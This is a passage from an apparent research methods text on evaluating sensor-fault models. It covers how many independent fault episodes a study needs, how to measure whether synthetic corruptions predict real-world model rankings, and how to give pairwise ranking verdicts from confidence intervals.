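The number of fault episodes matters more than the number of readings, since thousands of readings from one broken sensor still describe one fault. Suppose the difference between two models' errors varies from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the true average difference is 0.1. A study would need about 70 independent episodes for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. One plant may not have that many, so several operators might have to pool their records.

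The analysis should report each level of proxy validity separately. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which compares simulated and real tests of robot-control models, offers suitable measures. It uses rank correlation to compare the order of the models, a separate measure for ranking mistakes between models that are far apart, and the average absolute difference between simulated and real sensitivity to each disturbance. To check whether models fail in the same way under synthetic corruptions and real conditions, the researchers could compare how often each model gives estimates that are too high, too low or frozen, and how long it takes to recover after the sensor is repaired.

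Zhi and colleagues give each pair of models one of three verdicts, based on confidence intervals for the difference between their scores on each test. The order is preserved if both intervals lie on the same side of zero, reversed if they lie on opposite sides, and unresolved if either includes zero. Fair resampling would mean drawing whole fault episodes and using the same draw for every model. The researchers should apply the same procedure to the ranking on clean data, because injected faults help in choosing a model only if they predict the recorded results better than clean data does.
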